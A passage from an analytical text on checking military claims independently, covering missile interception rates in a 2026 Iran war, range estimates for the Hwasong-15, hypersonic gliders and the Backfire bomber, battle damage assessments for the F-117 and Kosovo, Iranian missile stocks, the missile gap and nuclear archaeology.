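The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington group that promotes military cooperation with Israel, published a regional estimate that month. Cicurel (2026), in *The Eroding Shield*, says American, Israeli and Arab defences intercepted over 90 per cent of Iran's missiles and drones. His totals allow a rough check:

| Weapon | Launched | Hits | Share that hit |
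|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 1,560 | over 90 | 5.8% |
| Drones | 3,770 | over 180 | 4.8% |

About 95 per cent of these weapons did not hit anything on Cicurel's list. That is consistent with his interception rate, but the 95 per cent also includes weapons that failed or missed. His totals do not support his statement that drones evaded interception at higher rates than ballistic missiles. Drones made twice as many hits as the missiles, but Iran launched more than twice as many drones. The difference in hit rates is small, and both hit counts are minimums, so neither weapon was clearly better at reaching targets.

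JINSA has an interest in the result, since it had long campaigned for the regional defence arrangements that Cicurel credits. The report is a useful compilation but not an independent measurement of the interception rate, because it has no separate count of the missiles and drones that the defences engaged.

#### Cluster warheads

Armstrong cites a reported interception rate of 92 per cent for about 450 missiles fired at Israel in the first four weeks. The Israeli army says more than half of Iran's missiles carried cluster warheads. Each warhead releases 24 to 80 bomblets over several miles, so one missile can produce dozens of impacts. The 150 bomblets that Armstrong says hit populated areas could have come from as few as two missiles.

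An interceptor can hit a missile that carries bomblets too late to stop the bomblets. This counts as a success if the criterion is hitting the missile, but not if it is protecting the ground below. Israeli officials reportedly acknowledged that they were letting some bomblets fall to save interceptors for larger warheads.

Cicurel reports that 3 per cent of missiles hit populated parts of Israel in the first two weeks, but about 27 per cent did from 13 to 22 March. An overall interception rate of 92 per cent could hide this change, because Iran fired most of its missiles early. For example, if 350 missiles had a 3 per cent hit rate and another 100 had a 27 per cent hit rate, the overall hit rate would be about 8 per cent.

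#### Missiles that got through in July

In July, Iranian missiles and drones again got through to American bases. In The Intercept's *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, an unnamed US official said that Iran had attacked at least nine American outposts since 9 July and caused "significant" damage at several. Attacks on Muwaffaq Salti airbase in Jordan on 17 and 18 July killed three American soldiers. Satellite images and videos indicated extensive damage at Tower 22, another American post in Jordan.

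The official said that American forces were short of interceptors, so they were letting some missiles through when they judged that no American lives were at risk. Those missiles would lower an interception rate calculated from all arriving missiles, but not one calculated only from attempted interceptions. Outsiders could confirm some of the damage, but they could not calculate either rate because US Central Command refused to discuss the number of strikes.

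## Missile and aircraft range from flight models

Outsiders often have to estimate a missile's maximum range without ever seeing it fly that far. They calculate it from a shorter flight or from photographs of the missile. The physics is well understood, so most disputes are about the inputs.

### North Korea's steep test in November 2017

On 29 November 2017 North Korea fired a new intercontinental ballistic missile, the Hwasong-15, almost straight up. 38 North's *North Korea's Third ICBM Launch* (2017) gives North Korea's published figures as a peak altitude of 4,475 km and a distance of 950 km. South Korea's military reported about 4,500 km and 960 km, so the height and distance were not in dispute. Analysts had to test North Korea's further claim, reported by the Arms Control Association, that the missile could carry a "super-heavy" nuclear warhead to any part of the US mainland.

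Flight time shows whether a missile flew steeply. In *North Korea’s Missile in New Test Would Have 4,500 km Range*, Wright (2017) noted that the missile in an earlier test took about 30 minutes to travel 700 km. A missile with a range of 1,000 km would have covered that distance in about 12 minutes, so the tested missile must have gone very high. Flight time can also confirm a stated altitude. An object thrown to 4,475 km would stay up for about 50 minutes, and a rocket would stay up a few minutes longer because it takes time to build up speed. This is consistent with the 53-minute flight reported in November.

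The next step is to calculate the missile's speed from its height. If air resistance is ignored and the missile is treated as having all its speed at ground level, conservation of energy gives:

speed = √(2 × 398,600 × (1 ÷ 6,371 − 1 ÷ 10,846)) ≈ 7.2 km/s

Here 398,600 is the constant for the Earth's gravity in kilometres and seconds, 6,371 km is the Earth's radius, and 10,846 km is the distance from the Earth's centre to the missile's highest point.

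The analyst then asks how far the same speed would carry the missile at the best launch angle. On a flat Earth the answer would be twice the height of a vertical throw, or 8,950 km. The real Earth curves away beneath the missile, which lets it go further:

range = 2 × 6,371 × arcsin(4,475 ÷ 6,371) ≈ 9,900 km

Allowing for the 950 km the missile travelled sideways adds only about 60 km.

David Wright, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, calculated a range of more than 13,000 km in *North Korea's Longest Missile Test Yet* (2017). His figure is higher because a missile reaches a higher speed on a flatter path. While a rocket climbs vertically with its engines burning, gravity reduces its speed by nearly 10 metres per second every second. On a flatter path, gravity pulls mostly across the direction of travel and slows the rocket less. A range of 13,000 km requires about 7.6 km/s, and gravity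 would remove the extra 0.4 km/s in about 40 seconds of vertical climb. A full flight model includes this effect because it calculates thrust, weight, drag and direction from moment to moment.

North Korea's test of 28 July 2017 shows a similar gap. The missile reached an altitude of 3,725 km, from which the energy method gives a range of about 8,000 km, while the published estimate was 10,500 km. The energy method is therefore useful as a quick lower limit, but only for a missile carrying the same load as in the test.

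#### What the test missile carried

Nobody outside North Korea knew how heavy that load was. Wright thought it was probably a very light mock warhead, in which case the missile could not carry a nuclear warhead 13,000 km. 38 North's model implied a test payload of about 150 kg and showed how much range a heavier one would cost:

| Calculation | Payload | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy only | As in the test | 9,900 km |
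| Full flight model | As in the test | 13,000 km |
| Full flight model | 500 kg | 8,500 km |

The missile could reach the whole US mainland if its range is 13,000 km, but only the western edge if its range is 8,500 km. The lower estimate assumes that the mock warhead in the test weighed 150 kg. If it was heavier, the missile is more powerful than 38 North estimated and could carry a 500 kg payload farther than 8,500 km.

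This test therefore neither supported nor refuted North Korea's claim about the whole mainland. The US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, went further and said the missile could hit "everywhere in the world". Even a range of 13,000 km is well short of the 20,000 km to the far side of the Earth.

### Hypersonic gliders

A hypersonic boost-glide weapon launches on a rocket like a ballistic missile's, then glides unpowered through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2020) compared American officials' statements about these weapons with the results of a flight model.

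The head of US Strategic Command told senators in 2019 that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that time or less, depending on its launch point. In 2020 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said hypersonic gliders were at least 20 times dimmer than the targets American satellites could track. General Greaves of the Missile Defense Agency had told the Senate that the country needed new satellites to detect them. Supporters also said gliders could manoeuvre past any defence.

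Cameron Tracy of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Wright, by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled the HTV-2, an experimental American glider with public test data. They assumed a mass of 1,000 kg and a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, meaning that the air holds the glider up with 2.6 times the force that slows it down. They took the ratio from Acton (2015), who had estimated it in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* from Pentagon data on the test flights. For comparison, they also modelled a ballistic warhead of the same mass on the same rocket.

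#### Speed

In their model, the glide begins ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km/s. Drag then cuts the glider's speed by about half over the next 6,000 km. The flight from western Russia to the eastern United States takes 25 minutes, five minutes less than a ballistic missile on the usual high arc but slightly more than one on a low, or depressed, trajectory. A depressed trajectory reduces a missile's range or payload somewhat.

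The general's figure of 15 minutes was for a glider launched much closer to the United States. A closer launch, for example from a submarine, would shorten a ballistic missile's flight just as much.

A better glider would not change this result much. Even one that lost no speed after the first ten minutes would need about 25 minutes to travel 8,500 km. Tracy and Wright calculated that a ballistic missile with a 500 kg warhead on a depressed trajectory could cover the same distance in about 21 minutes.

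Michael White, who directed the Pentagon's hypersonics research, accepted these flight times in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021), but said they were "not the relevant metric". The United States was developing shorter-range gliders with conventional warheads to supplement its aircraft and cruise missiles, which can take two hours or more to strike distant targets. A glider could hit the same targets in 10 to 20 minutes. This is a good argument for the American weapons, but it does not defend the general's claim to senators about an attack from Russia, which is wrong as a comparison of weapons fired from the same place.

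Critics also objected that the HTV-2 last flew in 2011 and that newer gliders are very different. Defense News' *In support of US hypersonic system development* (2021) argued that some of the details needed for a proper evaluation cannot be made public. Tracy replied that he had seen no evidence of significantly better designs, and that "just trust me" was not a scientific argument. One defence official pointed out that Russia and China had their own data and had chosen to invest heavily. That is weak evidence, since governments sometimes buy a weapon mainly because a rival has it.

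#### Visibility to satellites

Air friction makes a glider hot enough to glow brightly in infrared light. Tracy and Wright calculated its brightness and compared it with the faintest signal that two generations of American warning satellites could detect. The satellites' actual detection limits are secret, so they used outsiders' estimates.

Graham Candler and Ivett Leyva, aerospace engineers at the University of Minnesota and Texas A&M University, found a mistake in Tracy and Wright's heating calculation. *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission* (2022) showed that Tracy and Wright had tilted the glider's upper surface into the oncoming air. At that angle the glider's lift-to-drag ratio would be about 0.4 instead of 2.6, and it could not stay in level flight. With the nose higher, the upper surface is sheltered from the airflow and much cooler. The table gives the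 brightness of a glider at 6 km/s in kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power sent in one direction. Each kind of satellite has its own column because the two detect different ranges of infrared light.

| | Older satellites (DSP) | Newer satellites (SBIRS) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated detection limit | 20 | 6 |
| Tracy and Wright, 2020 | 43 | 370 |
| Candler and Leyva, 2022 | 3 | 22 |

With the corrected figures, the older satellites would miss the glider. The newer ones would still detect it, but its signal would be less than four times the detection limit instead of about 60 times.

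In a reply with the same title, Tracy and Wright (2023) accepted the new aerodynamic data as an improvement. Their flight times and ranges hardly changed because they depend mainly on the lift-to-drag ratio. They also cited an earlier simulation of the same glider by Qinglin Niu and colleagues, which gave about 100 kilowatts per steradian in conditions where Candler and Leyva found about 18. A difference in altitude explains part of this gap, and the rest is unexplained.

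A glider also gets dimmer as it slows. Tracy and Wright first calculated that the newer satellites would lose sight of it at 1.6 km/s, when it could turn no more than 200 km to either side. Candler and Leyva found that brightness falls roughly in proportion to the loss of speed, and extending their figures suggests that the satellites would lose sight of it at 3 to 4 km/s. If so, it would be out of sight for much longer and could turn further before ground radars detected it.

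Griffin's comparison may well have been correct. The exhaust of a large rocket emits more than 1,000 kilowatts per steradian, so a glider at 22 would be at least 45 times dimmer. But gliders are launched on the same large rockets, so satellites would see the launch, and newer satellites could probably follow the glider for much of its flight. White made a better case for new satellites, arguing that an interceptor needs precise, continuous tracking and not just detection. Tracy conceded that a very precise defence might need more satellites.

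#### Manoeuvre

Tracy and Wright agreed with the Pentagon that gliders fly too low for interceptors that work only in space, such as those of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Tracy thought this made little difference, because Russia or China could already overwhelm those defences with many ballistic missiles. White replied that defences matter much more in a regional war with conventional weapons.

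A glider loses speed sooner when it manoeuvres, because it turns by using some of its lift to push itself sideways and so sinks into denser air. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, took up White's point about regional defences and found that a glider would have to keep its speed up to evade the best interceptors that work inside the atmosphere. In *Drag race*, an opinion article, they argued that hypersonic weapons are slow enough for American defences to stop.

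Neither side had tracking data from a complete intercontinental glide, because the HTV-2 never finished a full test flight. Russia has fired its Kinzhal missile at Ukraine since 2022, but the Kinzhal is air-launched and has a much shorter range, so its combat record is a poor test of a model of intercontinental gliders.

Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. White ran the programme, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Study Says Hypersonic Missiles Slower and More Easily Detected* reports that Tracy and Wright wanted Congress to cut the programme's funding.

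### The range of the Backfire bomber

In August 1969 an American satellite photographed a new Soviet bomber, the Tu-22M, which NATO called Backfire. American agencies argued about its range for years. If it could reach the United States, arms negotiators would have to count it as an intercontinental bomber. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* reconstructs the dispute from declassified files and gives these figures for its range without refuelling:

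| Source | Nautical miles | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1976 | 3,525–4,150 | 6,530–7,690 |
| US Air Force, 1976 | 5,400 | 10,000 |
| Range known after the Cold War | 3,700 | 6,850 |

The article also says that the CIA put the range at 1,200 nautical miles (2,222 km). This is probably the amount by which the CIA cut the earlier estimate of 5,400, since that would leave 4,200, close to the top of the CIA's range of estimates.

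To estimate an aircraft's range, analysts measure it in photographs, work out how much fuel would fit inside, and use a standard formula for cruising flight:

range = speed × (lift ÷ drag) ÷ fuel consumption × ln(weight with full tanks ÷ weight with empty tanks)

Fuel consumption here is the weight of fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust. Because the terms are multiplied together, small errors in the same direction compound. The Air Force's figure was 46 per cent too high. An error that large could come from being about 13 per cent too generous about each of three things: the aerodynamics, the engines and the last term, which depends on the fuel load.

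#### Why the estimates differed

Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, asked why the CIA's new figure was so much lower than those from two aircraft manufacturers, Britain's Royal Air Force and his own service's technical analysts. The CIA answered that the four higher estimates shared the same unproven assumptions. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed, since all four assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines were based on an improved version of a supersonic airliner's, and that aerodynamics were ideal at take-off and in cruise.

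The CIA had new intelligence that changed those assumptions. Its exact nature is still secret, but the markings on the agency's report show that it included satellite images and intercepted communications.

Keegan argued that a later version of the bomber would fly further because it had a larger wing. The CIA cited an unpublished NASA study that found that the wing's extra drag cancelled the benefit.

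The agencies also disagreed about how the Soviet Union would fly the bomber. The Air Force based its case partly on a high-altitude, subsonic flight, which saves fuel. The Backfire's shape suggested that it would instead fly low and make supersonic dashes near heavily defended targets. A naval intelligence officer wrote that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

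Each side suspected the other's motives. Press articles accused the CIA of slanting its estimate to suit the administration's policy, although other agencies had known about the new analysis since April 1975, well before the public row. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which did the CIA's analysis, later told the aviation writer Bill Sweetman that Keegan had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless it changed its numbers. This allegation comes only from that engineer.

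#### An estimate from one photograph

Sweetman and a colleague at the British magazine *Flight International* made their own estimate in the late 1970s. They worked from the aircraft's estimated dimensions and a grainy photograph that a rival magazine had published in January 1977. They traced the photograph, drew plan and side views, and measured the space for fuel. The thin outer wings could hold little, and the tanks could not extend as far as the cockpit because the weight of the fuel would have unbalanced the aircraft.

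Sweetman concluded that the Backfire carried 50 tonnes of fuel and could not fly as far as the US Air Force claimed. Britain's defence ministry told a magazine that he was wrong. In 1992 he obtained a fact sheet from the manufacturer, Tupolev, that gave the fuel load as 54 tonnes, which meant his estimate was 7 per cent too low.

The later record supports the CIA, though the true figure is near the low end of the CIA's estimates. The Space Review gives no flight profile for the 3,700 nautical miles, and a bomber flying low or at supersonic speed would not get that far. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) records that Moscow consistently cited limits on the Backfire's range and design. Moscow's account of the range was closer to the truth than the Air Force's, although the Soviet Union had an obvious interest in understating it.

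Even a correct range estimate did not show how the Soviet Union would use the Backfire. The bomber could reach many American targets if refuelled in flight, but the Soviet Union had few tankers and was not building many more. The two countries eventually agreed not to count the Backfire as an intercontinental bomber as long as it carried no refuelling equipment.

### Checking a flight model

Readers can check a model only if the analyst publishes the inputs. Candler and Leyva could find the heating mistake because Tracy and Wright had printed their equations and the shape of the glider. Tracy has since released a glider simulator, described in the *HGVS user manual*, so others can run flights too. Outsiders still cannot check how the CIA reached its Backfire estimate, so they know the estimate was accurate but not which evidence made it accurate.

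The analyst should also show how much the answer moves when a doubtful input changes. 38 North did this for North Korea's payload. For a glider, a simple formula shows which inputs matter:

range = ½ × Earth's radius × lift-to-drag ratio × ln(1 ÷ (1 − speed² ÷ orbital speed²))

With an orbital speed of 7.9 km/s and Tracy and Wright's other figures, this gives:

½ × 6,371 × 2.6 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − 6.1² ÷ 7.9²)) ≈ 7,500 km

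Range is proportional to the lift-to-drag ratio, so a glider with a ratio of 3.0 instead of 2.6 would fly 15 per cent further. The online supplement to Wright and Tracy's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023) has an appendix on the effect of raising this ratio.

A good model should also reproduce the range of a system whose range is already known. Tracy and Wright's model gave 7,630 km for an HTV-2 glide that Acton had put at 7,500 km, but both figures rest on Acton's lift-to-drag ratio. The match therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the HTV-2 could fly that far. A stronger check uses a measurement that was not used to build the model. For a ballistic missile, this could be the range of an older type that has flown its full distance in tests. Sweetman waited about fifteen years for such a check on the Backfire, until Tupolev published the aircraft's fuel load.

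## Weapons destroyed, weapons surviving and stockpile size

A count of what an enemy has lost, or still has, is seldom checked as Sweetman's Backfire estimate eventually was, because the enemy knows the answer and has good reason to hide it. Armed forces rely instead on *battle damage assessment*, an estimate made during or after a war of what an attack destroyed.

### Why damage claims run high

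Most errors in damage reports inflate the total, because crews nearly always report the tanks they destroy but may also report misses that they believe were hits.

Two crews can also report hitting the same tank, or a crew can bomb a decoy. When NATO reviewed 181 reported strikes on armour in its 1999 Kosovo campaign, it found that 19 were duplicates and nine had hit decoys, or 15 per cent in all. A Yugoslav official told The Independent, in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, that troops fired their missiles and then replaced the batteries with mock-ups before NATO's aircraft could return.

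The number of hits can exceed the number of targets hit. At Tallil airfield in Iraq in 1991, at least seven laser-guided bombs hit one bunker, although aircraft video showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage.

The wording also changes as a claim is passed up. A crew reports a hit, a summary lists it as "damaged or destroyed", and a minister announces it as "destroyed". When a bomb closes a tunnel at an underground base, every missile inside may be counted as lost, although the missiles are out of use only until someone digs them out.

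Air forces know about these errors and sometimes correct for them. In 1991 American analysts credited A-10 pilots with one tank for every three they claimed, but they discounted claims from some other aircraft less.

### The F-117 in 1991

The Pentagon told Congress that F-117 stealth aircraft had dropped 2,040 bombs in the Gulf War and that 1,634 of them, or 80 per cent, had hit their targets. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the unclassified version of a report finished a year earlier, compared this claim with the records behind it.

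The F-117 wing kept a database of every strike, based mainly on video from the aircraft. It listed 1,677 hits. The auditors looked for listed hits where the rest of the record was missing or inconsistent with a hit.

| Problem with the record | Reported hits affected |
|---|---|
| A distance by which the bomb missed | 360 |
| No video | 96 |
| Faulty video, or impact not recorded | 69 |
| Remarks that contradicted the hit | 49 |
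| Total, counting each hit once | 535 |

The contradictory remarks included "Dud wpn" and "Hit on wrong bunker". Many of these entries arose because the wing had changed what it counted as a hit. In peacetime training, it treated a bomb that landed more than 3 feet from its aiming point as a gross error and counted any drop without video as a miss. During the war, it counted a bomb as a hit if it had probably harmed the enemy, and it accepted a pilot's word when there was no video.

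Removing all 535 leaves 1,142 hits from 2,040 bombs, or 56 per cent. GAO rounded this to about 55 per cent and gave it as a worst case, with the Pentagon's 80 per cent as the upper limit. The 55 per cent figure is probably too low, because half of the 360 recorded miss distances were under 5 metres, and a large bomb that lands 5 metres from a radar will usually wreck it. Accepting the near misses and removing only the entries in the other three rows gives a rate of at least 72 per cent, although one of those near misses missed by 164.5 metres.

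GAO also counted the strikes that never happened. Of 2,271 planned strikes, 569 ended without a bomb being dropped, mostly because of bad weather. The chance that a planned strike would drop its bombs and hit was therefore:

0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 41 per cent

0.75 × 0.80 = 60 per cent

These figures are useful to a planner, but their denominator differs from the Pentagon's. GAO's covering letter nevertheless called 41 to 60 per cent the "bomb hit rate" and compared it with the official 80 per cent. The Pentagon made the same mistake and understated its own hit rate, replying that two out of every five bombs delivered had been on target, when by GAO's count at least 55 in every 100 bombs dropped were.

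The audit found the 80 per cent figure unsupported but did not refute it. The auditors could not rescore each bomb because some tapes were missing, mislabelled or recorded over. They also had no evidence of their own, since GAO used the same data, compiled for the wartime commanders, that the Pentagon and the manufacturers had used. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* criticised the 1996 summary for leaving the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs were no better than older weapons. The full report is more favourable, and says the F-117 may have been the most accurate aircraft in the war.

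### Armour in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslav forces from March to June 1999, after which investigators could search the ground. In the campaign's last days, American military leaders claimed to have destroyed half of the 300 tanks in Kosovo, according to NDU Press (2019). General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, lowered the claim to 110 destroyed as observers watched the Serbs drive their armour out. That June, the Pentagon tentatively estimated 120.

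Clark then ordered a review. The Independent reported that a team of 35 experts visited 429 locations in July and interviewed witnesses. NATO published the results in September. In May 2000 Newsweek published lower figures from an internal US Air Force document on the ground search. The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo* gives Newsweek's numbers.

| | Estimates in June 1999 | NATO's review, September 1999 | Verifiably destroyed, according to Newsweek |
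|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 110–120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured carriers | 210–220 | 153 | 18 |
| Guns and mortars | 449–450 | 389 | 20 |

Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, reports that searchers recorded 58 accurate strikes, while NATO had confirmed 744.

The second and third columns measure different things. NATO's count of 93 tanks combined 26 "catastrophic kills" confirmed on site with 67 strikes supported by more than one source. The reviewers had evidence of a hit but no wreck for the 67, and they could neither confirm nor rule out another 60 reported strikes. The Pentagon had described its June figures as equipment destroyed, and the Los Angeles Times (2000) also called all 93 tanks destroyed.

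The count of 26 wrecks and Newsweek's count of 14 tanks may be compatible. The Independent says the 181 reported strikes were against tanks and self-propelled guns, so the 26 wrecks could be 14 tanks and 12 guns. If so, the 93 were not all tanks either.

The dispute was mainly about the missing wrecks. General John Corley, who led the assessment, argued that the Serbs had towed damaged vehicles away and that scars in the ground clearly showed this. A letter in Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) quoted the team's own finding of "no evidence of equipment removal", such as tracks from a heavy transporter. The writer added that NATO's analysts believed they had watched perhaps 90 per cent of the Serb withdrawal.

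The searchers found wrecks for 15 per cent of the tanks in NATO's count, 12 per cent of the carriers and 5 per cent of the guns. That pattern would fit both Corley's explanation and the critics', since a mortar is easier than a tank to carry off and also easier to fake.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* denied that anyone had suppressed a report, and said Newsweek had obtained a working draft of one part of the study. This is a fair point about the alleged cover-up, but it does not change the number of wrecks found. A ground search weeks after a war gives a minimum for vehicles destroyed, and NATO's 93 is a reasonable count of vehicles hit. The claim that NATO destroyed 110 or more tanks is unsupported, and so is the Serbian claim, made by General Nebojsa Pavkovic, that his army lost seven, half the number the searchers found.

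### Iran's missile force in 2026

On 9 March 2026 Trump said Iran had "nothing left in a military sense". On 8 April Hegseth said the campaign had left Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come". The White House said in April that Iran's missile arsenal and production capacity had been "razed", according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*.

Much of that arsenal was inside mountains. The Pentagon had few bombs that could reach it and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so it often chose to seal the entrances instead. In the first week, To Vima's *Iran's underground missile cities have become one of its biggest vulnerabilities* described the weapons as "apparently" entombed, which was a reasonable reading of the pictures at the time.

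#### Open entrances and usable missiles

In late May CNN published a count based on satellite images. According to Gulf Daily News, CNN found that Iran had used bulldozers and dump trucks to clear 50 of 69 tunnel entrances struck at 18 underground bases, and had filled nearly all the craters in the access roads. In its opening sentence, the newspaper wrongly calls the 50 entrances "facilities", though CNN had examined only 18 bases.

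A photograph of an open entrance shows that a vehicle may be able to drive in. To conclude that Iran can fire missiles from the base, an analyst must also assume that:

- the tunnel behind the entrance has not collapsed;
- the missiles inside are undamaged;
- a working launcher can reach them;
- a crew is available to fire them.

CNN's experts made these assumptions and estimated that about 1,000 missiles remained underground. A researcher quoted in L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities* said nothing prevented Iran from arming its launchers. The inference was sound, because Iran had fired from dug-out bases during the war. However, the figure of 1,000 is an expert opinion rather than a count from images.

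American intelligence agencies had already reached a similar conclusion. The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) carries The New York Times' account of classified assessments from early May, as described by officials. The agencies believed that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its pre-war missiles. They thought about 90 per cent of its underground sites were "partially or fully operational", including 30 of the 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. CNN's lower share of 72 per cent is consistent with these last two figures because CNN counted entrances, and a base with four entrances is partly usable when only one is open.

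A White House spokesperson, Olivia Wales, answered that anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military was delusional or a mouthpiece for its Revolutionary Guard, but she gave no figures. Outsiders can't read the assessments, but the attacks on American bases in July disproved the claim that Iran would be ineffective for years.

The official statements were closer to the truth while the bombing lasted. Israel's army said that 70 per cent of Iran's launchers were disabled by the 16th day, and CSIS found that Iranian launches fell sharply after the first four days. But "disabled" could include an intact launcher trapped behind rubble. Aircraft could keep it trapped only by attacking the bulldozers clearing the rubble, and most of those attacks stopped with the ceasefire in April.

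#### Counting what is left

By November officials were giving numbers of missiles. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* relays an American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* cites a separate report of at least 1,700, with about 50 more built each month. An analyst can test such figures with simple bookkeeping:

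missiles left = pre-war stock + missiles built − missiles fired − missiles destroyed

The Jerusalem Post says that 1,500 is over half the estimated pre-war stock, so that stock was below 3,000. By JINSA's count in March, Iran had fired about 1,560 ballistic missiles. Seven months of production at 50 a month would add 350:

3,000 + 350 − 1,560 = 1,790

This is a maximum, since it does not subtract the missiles destroyed by bombing or those fired later. The lower end of the American range therefore fits, but 2,500 and the 70 per cent reported in May do not. If 1,560 missiles were only 30 per cent of the stock, Iran must have started with at least 5,200.

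The most likely explanation is that the figures cover different weapons. The May estimate included cruise missiles, and estimates of the pre-war stock may leave out short-range types. Alternatively, the pre-war figure may be wrong. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

Prewar production estimates varied even more. *Always Be Casting* (Parkin, 2025) cites an American official's estimate of 50 ballistic missiles a month and an Israeli one of 240. The Israeli figure depended on a factory that Iran had not finished, so it was partly a forecast. It also doesn't match the accompanying annual total of 2,400, since 240 a month would be 2,880 a year.

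In *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure After Epic Fury*, Lair, Hosford and colleagues checked the White House's claim about production against images of the three largest missile factories. The plants that make rocket propellant were still out of action and full of rubble. The White House was therefore largely right about those plants, though the researchers thought Iran could restore any one site within a year. New missiles probably came from parts made before the war.

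The researchers used the images to class one entrance to a tunnel complex in Khojir as probably open, two as uncertain and the largest as sealed. They saw so little activity there that they doubted a Wall Street Journal report that missiles were being assembled under Khojir. At another complex they saw canisters 5 to 13 metres long, and said only that these may have held missiles.

### Damage to American bases

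The US government published much less about damage to its own side. BBC Verify counted at least 20 damaged US military sites, comparing satellite images from foreign suppliers with older ones from Planet, according to a reprint in Graphic Online, *Iran attacks damage 20 US military sites since start of war*. A US defence official declined to comment, citing operational security.

The published totals rose over time. Ara's *The military cost of the Iran war for the United States* reports CNN's count of 16 sites, compared with the Washington Post's 15 and the BBC's 20. The later CBS total of 31 included diplomatic sites. A higher later count may reflect new attacks, better pictures or a wider definition.

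Outsiders can exaggerate damage in the same way air forces do. The BBC reported damage to three of the eight THAAD missile defence batteries that the United States is known to operate. IBTimes UK called this "the loss of three THAAD batteries". But a battery has a radar, several launchers and a control post spread over a wide area, and the image IBTimes UK describes from the Jordanian base showed a blackened radar with debris around it. That is a serious loss, since the battery depends on its radar, but the launchers might have survived and the army could in principle replace the radar.

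### The missile gap

The supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles was an error in estimating an unseen stockpile. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile, the R-7, in 1957, but American analysts had little idea how many were ready to fire. In early 1960, they forecast 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, based on what Soviet factories could build.

U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and found no missile bases beyond the test range. But the flights had covered only a fraction of the country, so there could have been bases elsewhere. To rule that out, analysts needed pictures of nearly every place where a base could be.

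Corona, the first American photographic satellite, covered more Soviet territory on its first successful mission, in August 1960, than all the U-2 flights together. The R-7 missile was so large that it travelled by rail and needed a massive launch pad, so analysts could concentrate their search on the railways. They had photographs of most of the suspected areas by the summer of 1961.

In June the intelligence agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, although the Navy's analysts thought it was much smaller. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high, as the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States had more missiles, and in October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that its nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's.

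The photographs were independent of Khrushchev's boasts, but the agencies that interpreted them had also made the earlier estimates. While the photographs stayed secret, the public had to rely on Gilpatric's word for what they showed.

### Plutonium production and reactor graphite

Plutonium is harder to find by satellite than launch pads are, because a country's whole stock would fit in a small building. Inspectors can instead check the stock by starting from the reactors that made it. Steve Fetter, later co-author of the estimate for Israel's defences, proposed a method for this in 1993 and called it nuclear archaeology.

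Many military reactors contain a large stack of graphite blocks, which slow the neutrons down. Some of those neutrons turn uranium in the fuel into plutonium. Operators replace the fuel often, but most of the graphite stays for the life of the reactor, and neutrons change the traces of other elements in it. Boron is one example. Natural boron has about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11. Boron-10 absorbs slow neutrons hundreds of thousands of times more readily, so the ratio falls as the reactor runs:

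ratio now = original ratio × e^(−absorption × exposure)

For slow neutrons, the absorption term for boron-10 is about 3.84 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres. If the ratio in a sample has fallen to a quarter of its natural value, the exposure was:

ln 4 ÷ (3.84 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre

Almost no boron-10 is left in a reactor that has run for decades, so analysts use titanium, whose isotopes change more slowly. They drill samples from many parts of the graphite stack because neutron exposure varies across it, then use a computer model of the reactor to convert the exposures into the total amount of plutonium produced.

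The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States developed the method and tested it on a power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales. The analysts made their estimate without knowing the operator's figure. Most methods in this field never undergo this kind of test. With good samples and reactor drawings, the method can estimate a reactor's lifetime production to within a few per cent.

Whether an error of 2 per cent is acceptable depends on the size of the programme. It amounts to 2 tonnes in a programme that made 100 tonnes of plutonium, enough for about 500 bombs at 4 kg each, but only 1 kg in one that made 50 kg, which is less than one bomb needs. The method also does not show where the plutonium went, and a government could cheat by replacing graphite or hiding a reactor.

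North Korea would be a suitable case because it has a small programme and a graphite reactor at Yongbyon. It declared its plutonium production in 2008, but the talks broke down that December over how to verify the declaration, including whether inspectors could take samples.

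## Errors in independent estimates and how to report uncertainty

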